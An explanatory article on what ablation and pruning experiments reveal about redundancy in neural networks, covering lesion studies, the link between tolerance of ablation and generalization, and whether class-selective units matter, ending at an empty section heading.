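# What ablation and pruning studies show about redundancy in neural networks

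## What do ablation and pruning measure, and what could a harmless removal mean?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple connected elements. Ablation and pruning both remove parts of a network after training. Researchers mostly use ablation to find out what a part contributes, and pruning to make the network smaller and reduce the computation it needs. Surprisingly, a network often keeps about the same accuracy after losing one element, or even most of its connections. This is usually called redundancy, but the term covers several different arrangements, which have different implications for explaining how the network works.

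### Units, weights and accuracy

A *unit* is one neuron of a fully connected layer or one feature map of a convolutional layer. In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. A convolutional layer applies the same small pattern detector at every position of an image. For a given input, each unit has a numerical value called its *activation*. Each connection multiplies the activation passing along it by a *weight*. A unit adds up the weighted activations it receives and a constant called the *bias*, then usually applies a simple function to the total, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Papers in this area also use *single direction* to mean the activation of one unit or of one fixed linear combination of units, such as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second.

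The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the *logit*, and the network's answer is the class with the largest logit. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, so it depends only on which logit is largest. On a picture of a cat, a network that gives "cat" 9 and "dog" 1 scores the same as one that gives "cat" 4.1 and "dog" 4.0, although a small change in the logits could make the second network wrong.

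Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps to reduce its error on a set of examples. Training accuracy is accuracy on those examples, and test accuracy is accuracy on examples left out of training. Training accuracy can be much higher than test accuracy. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) describes a network that can classify the dog photographs it trained on but fails on new photographs of the same dog. Such a network has memorized its examples rather than generalized, which would require doing well on the new photographs.

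*Dropout*, a common training technique, switches off a random selection of units at each training step, which penalizes solutions that rely too heavily on a few of them. *Batch normalization*, another common technique, rescales each unit's values to a standard average and spread across the current group of examples, then applies a learned scale and shift.

### Two kinds of removal

Ablating a unit means fixing its activation at a constant, so that it no longer depends on the input, and leaving the rest of the network alone. The experimenter measures accuracy on the same inputs before and after the ablation and takes the difference. The experimenter can also ablate more and more units, usually in random order, and plot accuracy against the number ablated, which gives a *cumulative ablation curve*.

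The choice of constant can change the result of an ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which studies proposed mechanisms inside language models, warns that zero, the obvious choice, is an arbitrary value for the model and not necessarily a neutral one. Suppose a unit's activation stays between 4.9 and 5.1 whatever the input. The unit carries almost no information about the input, but the next layer's biases have adjusted to a steady 5, so setting it to zero can wreck the output. Setting it to its mean of 5 would change almost nothing. Someone who tried only zero would conclude that the unit was important, but it matters only as a constant that a bias could replace. Another method, *optimal ablation*, uses whichever constant reduces the model's performance least.

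Another method replaces the activation with its value on a different input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) calls this resample ablation, but notes that "ablation" usually suggests deletion and that the broader term for swapping one activation for another is *activation patching*. The distinction matters because patching adds information as well as removing it.

Pruning permanently removes weights, either individually (unstructured pruning) or in whole units, layers or other blocks (structured pruning). A *mask*, a list of zeros and ones, records which weights are removed, and the *share of weights kept* is the percentage that remains. Deleting all of a unit's outgoing weights has exactly the same effect as ablating the unit by fixing its activation at zero. However, pruning is often followed by further training. An ablation test shows whether the remaining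 parts can already perform the task, while pruning with retraining shows whether they can learn to perform it, which is a much easier test to pass.

### From brain lesions to graceful degradation

Damaging a system to find out what its parts do is an old method in neuroscience. The American psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats, destroyed parts of their cerebral cortex and tested what they could still do. Lashley (1926), in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, recalled a 1920 experiment in which lesions covering 15 to 50 percent of the cortex, wherever they lay, had no effect on how fast the rats learned a motor habit. But Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, reported that rats lost the habit of telling a bright compartment from a dark one only after damage to the visual cortex, while their maze habit suffered in proportion to the amount of cortex destroyed, regardless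 of place. The effect also depended on the difficulty of the maze. Lesions of more than 15 percent seriously disturbed the running of a complex maze, while lesions of up to 50 percent left a simpler maze habit untouched. These ideas are still known as *equipotentiality*, the capacity of intact tissue to take over what destroyed tissue did, and *mass action*, the loss of efficiency in proportion to the extent of the injury.

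What Lashley's lesions proved has been disputed. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, reexamined Lashley's 1929 retention data and found that damage to the parietal cortex seemed to cause deficits more or less independent of total lesion size, which made the data questionable support for both principles. A textbook chapter, *How are memories stored*, criticizes the task because a rat can find its way by sight, smell, spatial sense or the feel of its own movements, so an animal that loses one kind of cue still has the others. That would be a set of separate backups rather than one memory spread over the whole cortex. Lashley had a partial answer. Blinding trained rats did not affect the maze habit, but destroying the visual cortex abolished it even in rats that had been blind throughout training, so that tissue contributed more than sight. But he conceded that his results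 could mean either that the cells specialized for a habit were scattered widely and evenly or that there were no specialized cells at all.

The connectionists of the 1980s, who modelled thinking with networks of simple units, made the idea of spread-out storage concrete. In their 1986 chapter *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton credited Lashley with insisting on distributed representation, though they thought he had overstated the case. Their small worked example has four input units for the sight of a rose and four output units for its smell. Every input is +1 or −1, and every weight is +0.25 or −0.25. The signs of the weights are set so that the four contributions to each output agree and add up to +1 or −1. Removing one input unit shrinks each output to 0.75 of its size but leaves its sign correct. They called this *graceful degradation*, meaning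 that performance weakens with damage instead of collapsing at the first fault.

The same example also has a limit that is easy to work out. McClelland and colleagues show that one set of weights can hold a second association, the sight and smell of a steak, if the two sets of numbers are added together. When the last two input units are removed and the rose is presented, a network that stores only the rose still gets all four signs right, though every output falls to half its size. In a network that stores both associations, the same removal reduces two of the four outputs to zero. In this case, the network's tolerance for losing units depends partly on how much else those units do, which at least resembles what Lashley saw with his simple and complex mazes.

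### Necessary and sufficient

A unit is *necessary* for a behaviour if ablating it breaks the behaviour. It is *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when all the other units under test are ablated. The same definitions apply to a group of units removed or kept as a whole. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model trained on proteins, describes a necessity test that removes one component and a sufficiency test that removes everything except the proposed mechanism, then checks whether the target behaviour still appears. The results of both tests depend on the inputs, the value that replaces the ablated activations, and how much the behaviour must degrade to count as broken.

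A group of units can be necessary even when no single unit in it is. If two units do the same work, the network can lose either one without harm, but not both. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the general version, in which any number of redundant components can each be sufficient while none is necessary, so each looks dispensable when removed alone.

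The whole network is sufficient for everything it does, so finding that a group of components is sufficient for a behaviour means little unless the group is small. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), by Heimersheim and Nanda, notes that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest sufficient group. Other pathways may also be equally sufficient, which is why *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticizes the common step from "changing these components changes the behaviour" to "these components are *the* mechanism".

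That criticism uses "sufficient" in a second sense, common in work on patching, where a component is sufficient if changing its activation is enough to change the output. The two senses can give opposite impressions of the same unit. Suppose a model answers yes when its score is positive and no when it is negative, and the score is the sum of two units' contributions. Each unit contributes +1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, so the score on B is −1 and the answer is no. Ablating one unit on B gives −0.5, which is still no, so the unit looks unimportant. Replacing its contribution on B with the one from A gives −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, which changes the answer to yes, so the same unit looks decisive. Both measurements are correct, but an ablation effect depends on what the unit contributes on one input, while a patching effect depends on how much that contribution differs between two inputs. *A Theory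 of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* shows that neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions.

### Four structures that survive the loss of one unit

There are at least four possible reasons why ablating a unit would barely change accuracy. The examples for the first three use a network that is shown a picture of a cat and produces a single output score, where a positive score means "cat".

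Removing a unit may be harmless because the network has a copy of it. Suppose the score is max(u1, u2) − 0.5 and both units are at 1, so the score is 0.5. Ablating u1 to zero leaves the score at 0.5, because the maximum is still 1. Ablating both units lowers it to −0.5, and the network gets the cat wrong. This is an OR-gate, since either input is enough. The two units need not be active at the same time. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes backup components, which normally do not take part in a task and start to contribute only after a disruption elsewhere. Looking for copies by comparing activations in the undamaged network would miss these components.

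Removing a unit can be harmless because the network doesn't use it. Suppose the score is u1 − 0.5 + 0 × u2. The second unit may respond strongly to cats and to nothing else, so recordings of its activation would make it look like a perfect cat detector. But its outgoing weight is zero, so ablating it cannot change the score.

Suppose ten units each add 0.3 to a network's "cat" score, the bias is −1.5, and the network answers "cat" when the score is positive. A clear picture of a cat that activates all ten units scores 1.5. Removing the units one at a time lowers the score to 1.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the answer stays correct. The fifth removal brings the score to zero and the sixth makes it negative. The first four units all contributed to the score, but removing them didn't change accuracy on this picture. A blurrier picture that activates only six of the ten units starts at 0.3, so removing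 one active unit brings its score to zero.

Removing a unit can barely change overall accuracy even when one class depends on that unit entirely. In a test set of 10,000 images divided equally among 100 classes, each class has 100 images. If a unit is indispensable for one class and irrelevant to the others, removing it could make the network fail on all 100 images of that class, but overall accuracy would drop by at most one percentage point.

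The four arrangements look alike after one removal and come apart under further tests:

| Structure | A second unit removed | A large random group removed | One class tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Failure if the second unit is the partner, otherwise no change | Damage begins when the group contains both members of a pair | No loss until both copies are gone |
| Unused unit | No damage beyond what the second unit's own loss causes | Unused members of the group add nothing to the damage | No loss in any class |
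| Small votes | A slightly lower score, usually the same answer | Little change at first, then failure as scores cross zero | Borderline examples fail first |
| Specialist | Another class lost, if the second unit is also a specialist | Classes drop out roughly in step with the number of specialists removed | Large loss in one class |

For copies and specialists, the shape of a cumulative curve can be worked out by counting. If an experimenter removes a random tenth of all units, the chance of removing both members of a given pair is about one in a hundred; at half of all units, it is about one in four. A network built from pairs would therefore lose little at first, then fail faster as more units are removed. A network with one specialist per class would lose classes roughly in proportion to the units removed, which gives a straight line. Small votes can give a curve very much like the one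 for pairs, flat and then steep, so an experimenter cannot distinguish the two from the curve alone.

A more informative test is to ablate together all the units that were harmless to remove one at a time. The network should keep working if those units were unused, but break if they were copies of one another or each contributed a small vote. Removing just one unit and its suspected partner then helps to distinguish copies from small votes. Measuring accuracy separately for each class reveals specialists. Retraining between removals spoils these tests because the surviving units can take over a lost vote or relearn a lost class, so the network no longer shows how the original worked. Trained networks may also contain all four structures at once, and only experiments can determine the proportions.

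## Do networks that generalize well depend less on single directions?

How much ablation a network can tolerate might depend on what it has learned as well as on its size. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) argued that networks which memorize their training examples rely more on single directions than networks which generalize, and so fail after less ablation. Their experiments found this correlation, and later work has found versions of it in some settings. Low reliance on single directions probably doesn't cause a network to generalize, though, because several common training choices affect both generalization and the response to ablation.

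### Forcing networks to memorize

To ensure that networks memorized some of their training data, Morcos and colleagues shuffled the labels of a chosen fraction of the training images. Each label stayed as common as before but no longer related to its image, so a network could match the shuffled labels only by memorizing them.

They trained three kinds of network this way. The first was a perceptron, a fully connected network, with two hidden layers of 512 units, trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The second was an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The third was ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network with shortcuts around its layers, trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Both convolutional networks used batch normalization.

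The experimenters then set units to zero in ten different random orders and recorded accuracy on the training images. Test accuracy would not have been informative for networks trained on random labels, because such labels have no pattern that carries over to new images. In the perceptron they ablated units in all hidden layers, but in the convolutional networks they ablated only feature maps in the last three layers. In the CIFAR-10 network, those layers contain 1,536 of the 2,816 feature maps. The early layers, where the same paper reports that ablations do more damage, were left out.

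Accuracy started near 100 percent and fell to chance once every unit under test was removed. For all three kinds of network, those trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on true labels, though a larger share of shuffled labels did not always give a steeper drop.

Ablation only tests directions that line up with single units, so Morcos and colleagues also added random noise to all units at once, which pushes the activations along a random combination of units. They scaled the noise to how much each unit's activation normally varies. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on shuffled labels were again more fragile. The noise result is useful because it doesn't depend on zero being a sensible replacement value.

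### Two hundred networks trained on the same labels

Useful networks aren't trained on shuffled labels, so it is more interesting to compare networks that were trained on the same correctly labeled data but differ in how well they generalize. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same topology on unmodified CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

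The five networks that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. Across all 200 networks, those with larger generalization error had a smaller area under the cumulative ablation curve. This area is large when accuracy stays high as ablation proceeds. The networks fell into clusters with a jump between them. The authors suspected that training might be settling on a few kinds of solution, but they also saw the correlation within clusters.

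They then tried using the area to choose between models. They trained 192 CIFAR-10 models, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per training step). The area and test accuracy had a Spearman's correlation of 0.914, where 1 means two rankings agree exactly and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. When they drew 48 of the settings at random and picked the one with the largest area, it was the best setting 13 percent of the time, in the top five 83 percent and in the top ten 98 percent. A random pick would do so about 2, 10 and 21 percent of the time. The chosen model was on average one percentage point less accurate than the best available.

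The area under the ablation curve also tracked generalization within a single network during training. In an MNIST perceptron, the area began to fall when training and test loss separated, which is the usual sign of overfitting. (Loss measures error and also takes the network's confidence into account.) In a CIFAR-10 network, the Spearman correlation between the area and test loss over the course of training was −0.728. Some of that correlation may arise because the ablation curve starts at training accuracy, which rises early in training while test loss falls. An area that isn't corrected for this starting height would grow as the network learned, even if its dependence on single directions stayed the same.

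If networks that generalize well reliably depended less on single directions, engineers could measure that dependence to choose a model or decide when to stop training, without setting aside any test examples. Morcos and colleagues proposed this for cases where labelled data is scarce, and said that more complicated datasets would need further work.

### The learning rate, and other common causes

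The authors varied the learning rate across the 200 networks to get a wide range of generalization. The 192 models also differed in learning rate, so it could be a common cause of both how well the networks generalize and how much they depend on single directions.

In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and got a test error of 12 or 35 percent depending on the learning rate and its schedule. They argue that large steps push a network towards sparse features, meaning that only a few distinct features are active for any given input. Setting a unit to zero has very little effect if it is already at zero for most images. So a high learning rate could produce both good test accuracy and a flat ablation curve without either causing the other.

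Something similar happens with sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss rises when the weights are disturbed. Morcos and colleagues saw their result as consistent with the idea that flat solutions generalize better. However, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that sharpness tracks the learning rate even when this doesn't help predict generalization. Morcos and colleagues did not report a comparison of networks with one fixed learning rate that differed only in starting weights and data order, which would help separate the explanations for the ablation result.

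Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) ran the closest later test in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. They removed weights rather than units, without retraining, and measured the smallest share of weights a network could keep without its training loss rising by more than 10 percent. They compared this share with the generalization gap, the difference between test error and training error, in 324 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10.

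Their overall correlation was strong, but it came mostly from one setting. The table gives Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank every pair of networks in the same order and about 0 if they agree about as often as they disagree. A positive value means networks that could function with more of their weights removed had smaller gaps.

| What differed between the networks | Removing the smallest weights | Removing random weights |
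|---|---|---|
| All settings together | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Dropout rate only | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Depth only | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Width only | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Data augmentation only | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Weight decay only | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Dropout trains a network to work with parts missing, so it would make networks easier to prune whether or not ease of pruning is related to generalization. When networks differed only in weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or in data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), tolerance of pruning barely predicted which would generalize better.

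Kuhn and colleagues also found that their measure added very little information about the gap once the training settings were known, and they concluded that a direct causal link was somewhat less likely. A measure based on margins, the distances between training examples and the boundary where the network's answer would change, did much better on this test and had an overall correlation of 0.81. Margins could also explain part of the original finding. If memorized examples lie closer to the boundary, the same amount of damage will change more of the network's answers on them, even if the network relies on each unit to the same extent.

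Morcos and colleagues found that clamping feature maps to their means did significantly more damage than setting them to zero, although the mean might seem the gentler replacement. They gave no explanation, but one possible reason is that many units are at zero for most images. If a unit is at 0 for 90 percent of images and at 10 for the rest, its mean is 1. Setting it to 0 changes its activation on only 10 percent of images, while setting it to 1 changes its activation on all of them.

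Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found a few exceptions in fully connected networks, where replacing activations with their mean was slightly less harmful than replacing them with zero. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) checks a main result with three kinds of ablation because both replacements can push activations outside their normal range. Morcos and colleagues used zero for all their other ablation experiments, so their area may partly measure how often a network's units are already off, a property that Andriushchenko and colleagues link to the learning rate.

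### Why would memorization need more units?

Morcos and colleagues offered what they called a rough intuition for why networks that generalize well should depend less on single directions. They compared a network that stores the answer to every training image separately with one that has found the pattern behind the labels. The memorizing network should take longer to describe in full, even as briefly as possible, because a list of unrelated answers can't be compressed into a rule. It should therefore use more of its capacity, and so more directions, which makes a random removal more likely to hit one it depends on. In a footnote, they added the assumption that the memorizing network uses a non-negligible fraction of its capacity.

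This argument has two weak steps. The shortest possible description of a network limits how few units could do the job, but training doesn't search for the smallest solution, and a network that has learned a simple rule may still spread it over all its units. The last step also confuses the chance of hitting a unit that matters with the size of the damage. For example, two networks might each have 100 units and perform a task with ten classes. One memorizes the training images, and each of its units stores the answers for 1 percent of them. The other has learned a rule that uses only ten units, but it needs all ten to do better than guessing. Removing a random unit always lowers the memorizing network's accuracy by about one percentage point. It affects the other network only one time in ten, but then accuracy drops from 100 to 10 percent, so the average loss is nine points. After seven random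 removals, the network that learned the rule is more likely than not to be guessing, while the memorizing network still gets about 93 percent right.

So the argument needs a further premise, for example that a network which finds the rule also has more units than it needs to apply it. Evidence from individual images suggests what that premise may be. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10 percent of the labels wrong. For each of 1,000 correctly labelled and 1,000 mislabelled images, they searched for the feature maps that mattered most to that image and set them to zero one at a time until the network's answer changed. This took an average of 15.7 removals for a correctly labelled image and 5.1 for a mislabelled one. Removing the feature maps behind a mislabelled image also reduced accuracy on the rest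 of the training set by less than removing those behind a correctly labelled one.

This gives a simpler reason why networks trained on shuffled labels lose accuracy early in ablation. Each memorized answer depends on only a few feature maps, so removing a modest number is enough to lose it, however many units the network uses in total. This explanation is an inference, because Maini and colleagues chose which feature maps to remove, while Morcos and colleagues removed them at random. The feature maps that Maini and colleagues found were also scattered over many layers, so the 2018 experiments on convolutional networks, which ablated only the last three layers, reached only some of those that a memorized answer depends on.

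Later studies differ on whether particular neurons are responsible for memorization. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found a few critical neurons that mainly affected accuracy on rare subgroups of the training data. In image generators, *Finding NeMo* (2024) found single neurons that each held several memorized prompts, but the most strongly memorized prompts were spread over many neurons in various layers.

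*Reason to Rote* (2025) fits the capacity argument worst. It studied models that had memorized noisy examples in reasoning tasks, and found that memorization relied on the same computations as generalization. When the experimenters restored the activations from before memorization without changing the weights, the models largely lost the memorized answers and their accuracy on held-out examples returned to 100 percent. In that case, memorizing meant changing what existing units did, which doesn't require spare units.

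### The order of removal can reverse the result

Morcos and Barrett summarized the finding for general readers as networks that generalize better being "harder to break". This holds when units are removed at random, but Zhao and Zhang (2021) got the opposite result in *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity* when they chose which units to remove.

The experimenters trained 80 VGG16 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Randomizing some labels and varying the training method gave networks with test errors from 29 to 99 percent, although all of them fitted their training data almost perfectly. For each class, the experimenters ranked the units in a deep layer by how strongly each unit responded to images of that class. They then removed the most active units first and measured accuracy on that class alone. Accuracy fell to chance after fewer removals in networks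 that generalized better. When they removed the least active units first, the same networks kept their accuracy for longer.

Zhao and Zhang combined the two turning points and the area between the two curves into a linear formula for the generalization gap. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.979 with the true gaps in the 72 networks they used to fit it, and it also did well on the other eight. Many of these networks were trained on partly random labels, which makes the differences between them larger and easier to detect than in the 200 networks from 2018.

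Both findings can be true if a generalizing network handles each class with a small group of strongly active units that can partly substitute for one another. Random removal usually leaves some of the group in place, while targeted removal removes all of it. A class of memorized images, by contrast, could need many units in total, even though each image depends on only a few. Networks that generalize well would then depend heavily on a few directions per class and hardly at all on the rest, so it would be misleading to say that they depend less on single directions.

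Amjad and colleagues ranked units by mutual information with the class, which is how much a unit's activation reveals about the correct label, and removed the least informative units first. In an MNIST network, this did more damage than random removal when they ranked both hidden layers together. When they treated each layer separately, it usually did less damage than random removal, at least in networks whose units replace negative values with zero.

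This happens because first-layer units individually carry little information about the class, but all later layers depend on them. Ablating units by their rank across the whole network therefore removes the first layer first. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data reverses inside each group. The experimenters averaged over 35 to 50 networks per setting and deliberately avoided overfitting, so they did not test whether tolerance of ablation predicts generalization. But their results show that a curve pooling several layers or many kinds of unit can mislead. In one layer of 250 units in a CIFAR-10 network, about 70 were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing the other 180 had a negligible effect. Ablating the units in random order hides this difference because the curve shows only a gradual decline.

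### Batch normalization and dropout

Morcos and colleagues also asked whether common training techniques reduce reliance on single directions, and found that batch normalization appeared to. They compared four CIFAR-10 networks trained with it to four trained without it, and the networks trained with it kept their accuracy through substantially more ablation. Batch normalization also made individual feature maps less selective for one class.

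El Helou, Dümbgen and Süsstrunk (2020), in *AL2*, did not see this advantage under different conditions. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST with 75 percent of the labels wrong and ablated only the layer that feeds the final classifier. After 100 passes through the data, the area under the ablation curve was 35 out of 100 with or without batch normalization. After 700 passes, it was between 15 and 16 in both cases. Batch normalization may help a network learning true labels but not one memorizing false ones, though neither paper tests this directly.

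The same experiment often fits the original claim, since the area shrank as memorization set in. In the plain network, it fell from 35 to 15 while test accuracy dropped from 84 to 26 percent. With dropout, it fell from 82 to 41 while test accuracy dropped from 96 to 55 percent. However, a network that classifies every digit correctly matches the corrupted labels only a quarter of the time, so an area of 82 can't be raw accuracy on those labels. If El Helou and colleagues measured accuracy against the correct labels, each curve would start at roughly the test accuracy, and the area would shrink as test accuracy fell even if tolerance of ablation stayed the same.

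Unused units could also explain the batch-normalization curves. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that networks with batch normalization and a penalty on large weights can end up with many dead feature maps, which never activate for any input. On CIFAR-10, about 70 percent of feature maps were dead after training with the Adam algorithm, without hurting test accuracy, while none were dead after training with ordinary gradient descent to a comparable accuracy. Dead feature maps would flatten an ablation curve. But Morcos and colleagues mention dead feature maps in their networks *without* batch normalization, which counts against this explanation for their result.

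Morcos and colleagues expected dropout to protect a network against ablation only up to the fraction of units that it switches off in training. A memorizing network with enough capacity can store each answer in several units, but training doesn't favor more copies than the network needs to withstand dropout. Suppose training drops a fifth of the units at each step, and each answer is held by three units, any one of which is enough. Dropout removes all three 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³), but ablating a random 60 percent of units removes them about 22 percent of the time (0.6³).

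"On the importance of single directions for generalization" tested perceptrons trained on MNIST with dropout fractions of 10, 20 and 30 percent. Networks trained on true labels and networks trained on fully shuffled labels both lost little accuracy until the share of units ablated exceeded the dropout fraction used in training. Beyond that point, the networks with shuffled labels declined much faster, while those with true labels were about equally robust at all three dropout fractions. These results fit the explanation that networks that memorize their labels make just enough copies of each direction to withstand dropout. They would also fit a network in which many units each contribute a little to the output, with just enough margin to withstand dropout.

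Dropout doesn't reliably prevent memorization either. Maini and colleagues trained a network with standard dropout that still fitted 99.5 percent of the wrong labels in its training data. They then tried a variant designed to confine memorization to particular units. Some units stay on throughout training, while each training example also has a small set of extra units that switch on only when that example comes up. After training, they set all the extra units to zero. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the mislabelled training images fell from 99.3 to 3.1 percent, while test accuracy rose from 79.3 to 82.7 percent. Accuracy on the correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9 to 90.8 percent, and most of the images the network no longer classified correctly were ambiguous, unusual or wrongly labelled in the original dataset. Unlike the correlations across networks, this is an intervention within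 one network, and it shows that removing units that hold memorized answers can improve generalization. But the training method put the answers in those units, so the result doesn't show that ordinary networks store memorized answers in separate units.

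## Is a unit unimportant if removing it barely changes accuracy?

Cumulative ablation curves measure the effect of removing many random units, but they don't show which units matter most. Morcos and colleagues also removed units one at a time to test whether a network depends most on the units that respond most strongly to a single class. They found almost no relationship between a unit's preference for one class and the effect of removing it, and warned that studying such units could give a misleading picture of how a network works. In later experiments, removing one unit from a large network also rarely changed overall accuracy much. But when a network distinguishes hundreds of classes, removing one unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few of them.

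### Do the most selective units matter most?

*Class selectivity* is how much more a unit responds to its preferred class than to the others. To measure it, Morcos and colleagues calculated a unit's average activation on the test images of each class. (For a feature map, they first averaged over all positions in the image.) If m is the highest of these class averages and r is the average over all the other classes, then

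selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Selectivity is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A unit with an average activation of 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5.

The selectivity index leaves out activation size and outgoing weights, which both affect how much a unit matters. A unit that averages 0.03 on cats and 0.01 on everything else gets 0.5, the same as a unit whose activations are a hundred times larger. Even a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero can get 1. And if there are many classes, a unit can score high without favoring only one. Suppose a unit responds equally to 20 out of 365 classes and to nothing else. Its average activation on the 364 classes other than its top one is 19/364, or about 5 percent, of its activation on the top class, so its selectivity is 0.90.

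Morcos and colleagues pointed out a different limitation, that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. They repeated their tests with mutual information, which detects such units, and got similar results.

Researchers ablated each unit in three networks and compared the effect on test loss with the unit's selectivity. In an MNIST perceptron, selectivity and damage had a Spearman's correlation of only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had minimal impact. In a CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In an ImageNet network, selective feature maps were no more important than the rest.

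Despite these results, the total size of a unit's weights predicts fairly well how much damage its removal will do, and engineers often use it when pruning networks. Morcos and colleagues found that weight size had no correlation with selectivity in the ImageNet network and a negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network.

They suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network's performance. If so, it could be misleading to explain networks by analyzing these units or by searching for the image that most activates a unit, which were both popular methods. However, they had measured selectivity only for classes, and said it was unclear whether the result would hold for units selective for a feature, such as an edge or a texture.

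### The unit that responds to beds

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the single-unit test but also measured accuracy on each class. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet (1,000 object classes) and on Places (365 scene classes). In the AlexNet trained on Places, removing any one unit from the three layers they examined lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

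One unit in the last convolutional layer of this network responded to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15.

Each class has the same number of test images, so the change in overall accuracy is the average of the changes in the 365 classes. A loss of 23 points in one class therefore lowers overall accuracy by 23/365 = 0.06 points, and a loss of 15 points lowers it by 0.04. Working backwards, an overall loss of 0.2 points means that the losses in all classes, minus any gains, add up to about 0.2 × 365 = 73 points. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for about half of that. (This is only a rough figure, because the published accuracies have one decimal place.)

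The bed unit wasn't unusual. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, which accounts for 0.14 points of overall accuracy. Some classes also improved slightly when a unit was removed, which partly offset the losses in the average. Zhou and colleagues found no meaningful connection between those classes and what the unit responded to.

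Averaging over classes also affects which units look most important. Suppose that removing one unit lowers accuracy by one point on each of the 365 classes, while removing another lowers it by 50 points on only one class. The overall losses are 1 point and 0.14 points, so the first unit looks about seven times as important. Ranking units by overall loss therefore favors those that help many classes a little, which tend to have low class selectivity. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in their AlexNet, where removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less but did more damage to the worst-affected class. Removing units with larger weights did more damage by both measures.

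So the two studies don't contradict each other, but averaging can't explain everything that Morcos and colleagues found. It best explains their ImageNet result. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes, so a loss of 50 points in one class would cause a noticeable 5-point drop in overall accuracy. Yet removing many of the selective units in the MNIST perceptron had almost no effect. These units are more likely to have been duplicates, unused, or minor contributors than units that were important for one class but whose effect was hidden by averaging.

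### Could the class losses be luck?

A skeptic could reply that the largest drop among hundreds of classes will be large by chance. The ImageNet test has 50 images per class, so each image changes a class's accuracy by two points. Suppose an ablation changes whether the network is right on a random 4 percent of images, with as many gains as losses. Across 1,000 classes, the largest drop would typically be about five images, or 10 points, even though the unit had nothing to do with that class.

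The problem is smaller for the bed unit, because the Places test has more images per class. Zhou and colleagues report 200, while Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, report 100 for the validation set of the 365-class version. Under the same assumption, the class with the largest chance drop among the 365 would typically lose about 6 points with 100 images per class, or 4 points with 200. Chance probably inflates the smaller drops, and it may have pushed some units over the 10-point mark. But it is a very poor explanation for drops of 23 and 50 points, and it doesn't explain why a unit that responds to beds matters for bedrooms and youth hostels, or why removing the waterfall unit also hurt the classes for fountains and hot springs.

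Zhou and colleagues ran a comparison that also helps interpret the smaller drops. They rotated a layer's activations so that each new axis was a random mixture of all the units, then ablated one axis at a time. The worst-affected class generally lost more accuracy when they ablated a single unit than when they ablated a random mixture. Both tests take the largest drop across the same classes and images, so luck should inflate both results by similar amounts. The comparison also shows that single units in these networks differed from random directions.

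In another test, they trained five copies of AlexNet from different starting weights. They used three of them to fit a simple model that predicts, from what a unit responds to, which class will lose the most accuracy when that unit is removed. Its predictions were correct for 38 to 39 percent of units in the other two networks. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be correct 0.3 percent of the time, but that baseline is too low if some classes lose accuracy easily in every network.

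How much a class depends on one unit also varies with how the network is trained. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout that switched off half of the feature maps in the last convolutional layer at each step. Removing one unit from that layer did much less damage to the worst-affected class than in the original network, but removing one from the layer before did more. Overall accuracy was also 2 percent lower. Batch normalization reduced the largest class losses too, and overall accuracy stayed similar to the original network's.

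### Removing a class's most important units

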